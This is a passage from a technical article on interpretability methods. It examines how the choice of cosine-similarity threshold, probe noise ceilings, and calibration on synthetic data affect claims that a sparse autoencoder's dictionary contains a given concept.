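To see how much the threshold matters, suppose a researcher searches one dictionary for four concepts, A to D, and estimates the ceiling for each from repeated probes.

| Concept | Highest cosine | Ceiling | Cosine divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

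The next table lists the concepts that count as present if their score is at least as high as the threshold.

| Threshold | Present by cosine | Present after dividing by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| 0.3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | A, B | A, B |
| 0.7 | A | A, B |

The raw count falls from four concepts to one as the threshold rises, although the dictionary and the probes stay the same. Dividing by the ceiling changes only one of the four counts and doesn't determine which threshold is right, but it changes the order of the concepts. B's cosine is lower than A's but is as high as it can be with a noisy probe, so B's latent may well be the better match.

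The ceiling also affects how to interpret a low score. The probe for C is precise, so a cosine of 0.31 is fairly good evidence that no latent points along its direction. The probe for D is noisy, and a cosine of 0.12 would be only a little above the floor for Gemma-2-2B. Dividing D's score by the ceiling doesn't move it further from chance, because the floor must be divided by the same number, which raises the floor from 0.083 to 0.17.

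An error in the ceiling carries over to the corrected score. Cosines between pairs of toxicity probes ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33, which give ceilings of 0.41 to 0.57. With B's cosine of 0.50, the corrected score could be from 0.87 to 1.21. Since no true cosine can exceed 1, scores above 1 show that the correction is only an estimate.

### Alternatives to a single threshold

The simplest alternative is to report the count at many thresholds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does this for latents that reappear when researchers retrain an SAE on GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell as the threshold rose, so each percentage depends on the threshold chosen, but the SAE types ranked in the same order at every threshold tested. Standard SAEs had the most stable latents, followed by JumpReLU, then TopK and BatchTopK, which were almost tied.

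The choice of threshold may change which dictionary appears to contain more concepts. Suppose that one dictionary's highest cosines for four concepts are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another's are all 0.6. The first dictionary matches one concept at a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.7, while the second matches all four at 0.5 and none at 0.7. Plotting the number of matches at every threshold would show the two curves crossing, which a single threshold would hide.

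Leaving some cases undecided can also help. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* labels a latent stable if it has a match in every other SAE, unstable if it has none, and leaves the rest unlabelled. A similar rule for concepts would use several probes for each concept and count the concept as present only if the same latent passes the threshold with every probe.

Another approach is to set a threshold on the best latent's lead, meaning how far its cosine with the probe exceeds the second best's. In a random dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B, this lead would average only about 0.005, so a lead of 0.1 is unlikely to be luck. Unrelated noise in the probe lowers both cosines by about the same factor, which leaves their ratio nearly unchanged and makes the ceiling less of a problem. However, this method can fail when there is feature splitting. If two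 latents at right angles to each other share a concept equally, each can have a cosine of 0.71 with the probe, so neither has a lead and the rule would miss a split concept such as "starts with L".

A cutoff on detection performance is easier to interpret than a cutoff on cosine similarity. Someone who wants to monitor a model can decide what share of cases a latent may miss and set the recall cutoff to match. No single cosine guarantees a given recall for every concept, so the researcher has to run at least the top candidate latents on labelled data to measure recall.

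Latents with untrained encoder vectors can also score above chance at detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents whose encoder vectors stayed at their random starting values, so training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. In one comparison on a set of classification tasks, classifiers using the single latent with the largest difference in average activation between classes had an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.70 for a fully trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Among so many random directions, some will separate the classes fairly well by chance. An accuracy cutoff of 0.6 would therefore count many concepts as present in the SAE with the random encoder, so a useful cutoff has to take such a baseline into account.

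Some methods avoid a yes-or-no decision. Suvorikova and colleagues compare two SAEs by giving each latent a weight and dividing it among the latents of the other SAE. In one example, a latent from each SAE responds most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but this accounts for only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. A threshold would reduce this to a match or no match, which would hide that the second latent also corresponds to other latents in the first SAE.

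### Calibrating on data with known directions

Researchers can check a threshold on artificial data, because they know which directions the dictionary should contain. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and the correct number active at a time.

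In the first version of the test, all the directions occurred equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. But they recovered almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. TopK was the exception and recovered 99.9%.

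In the second, more realistic version, some directions occurred in about 1 in 16 activations and others in fewer than 1 in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still lack a concept, especially a rare one.

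A low threshold would have hidden this failure. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random vectors has an average cosine of about 0.35 with any given direction. A random dictionary of that size would count as recovering more than 95% of the true directions at a threshold of 0.3, and almost none at 0.8.

The test may be harder than the problem that SAEs face in language models. It has 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and each direction has an absolute cosine of about 0.37 with its nearest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the figure is about 0.15. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have this much overlap if it stored a billion concepts. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, though, because TopK recovered nearly every direction in the first version.

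Even a cosine of 0.8 with one direction leaves a vector room to align with others. In another experiment with a language model's activations, Korznikov and colleagues forced each decoder vector to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting vector. A JumpReLU SAE trained this way explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% without the restriction. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 with one direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a second direction at right angles to the first. A latent could therefore match a meaningless random vector at 0.8 and still have as high a cosine with a concept as the "starts with S" latent has with its probe.

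The artificial data also has to include concepts with the right number of dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a TopK SAE on artificial activations built from concepts that each occupied between 1 and 16 dimensions. With 64 latents active at a time, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, or 32 for a 16-dimensional concept, and explained 93% of the variance within that concept's dimensions. The factor of two suggests that the latents came in opposite pairs. If so, and if the pairs were at right angles to one another, a probe pointing in a random direction within those 16 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with its closest latent. A threshold of 0.7 would then usually reject the concept, even though the SAE represents it well.

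The same problem arises with simpler shapes, such as the loop formed by the days of the week. A dictionary needs three evenly spaced latents for every direction around a circle to have a cosine of at least 0.5 with one of them, four for a threshold of 0.7, and seven for 0.9. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of latents needed for a given precision grows much faster for concepts with more dimensions, unless enough latents can fire together. Whether a multidimensional concept passes a high threshold therefore depends partly on how finely the SAE has divided it.

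To calibrate a threshold for probes on the artificial data, a researcher would need to train probes on as many labelled examples as in the real study, find the closest latents, and see which cosines go with good detection. Comparing latents with the true directions instead would ignore the noise in the probes and make the threshold too strict. The artificial concepts also need to vary in strength as much as real ones do. In *SynthSAEBench*, more variable strengths raised cosines but lowered F1, so a threshold calibrated on concepts of steady strength would accept worse detectors when strengths vary.
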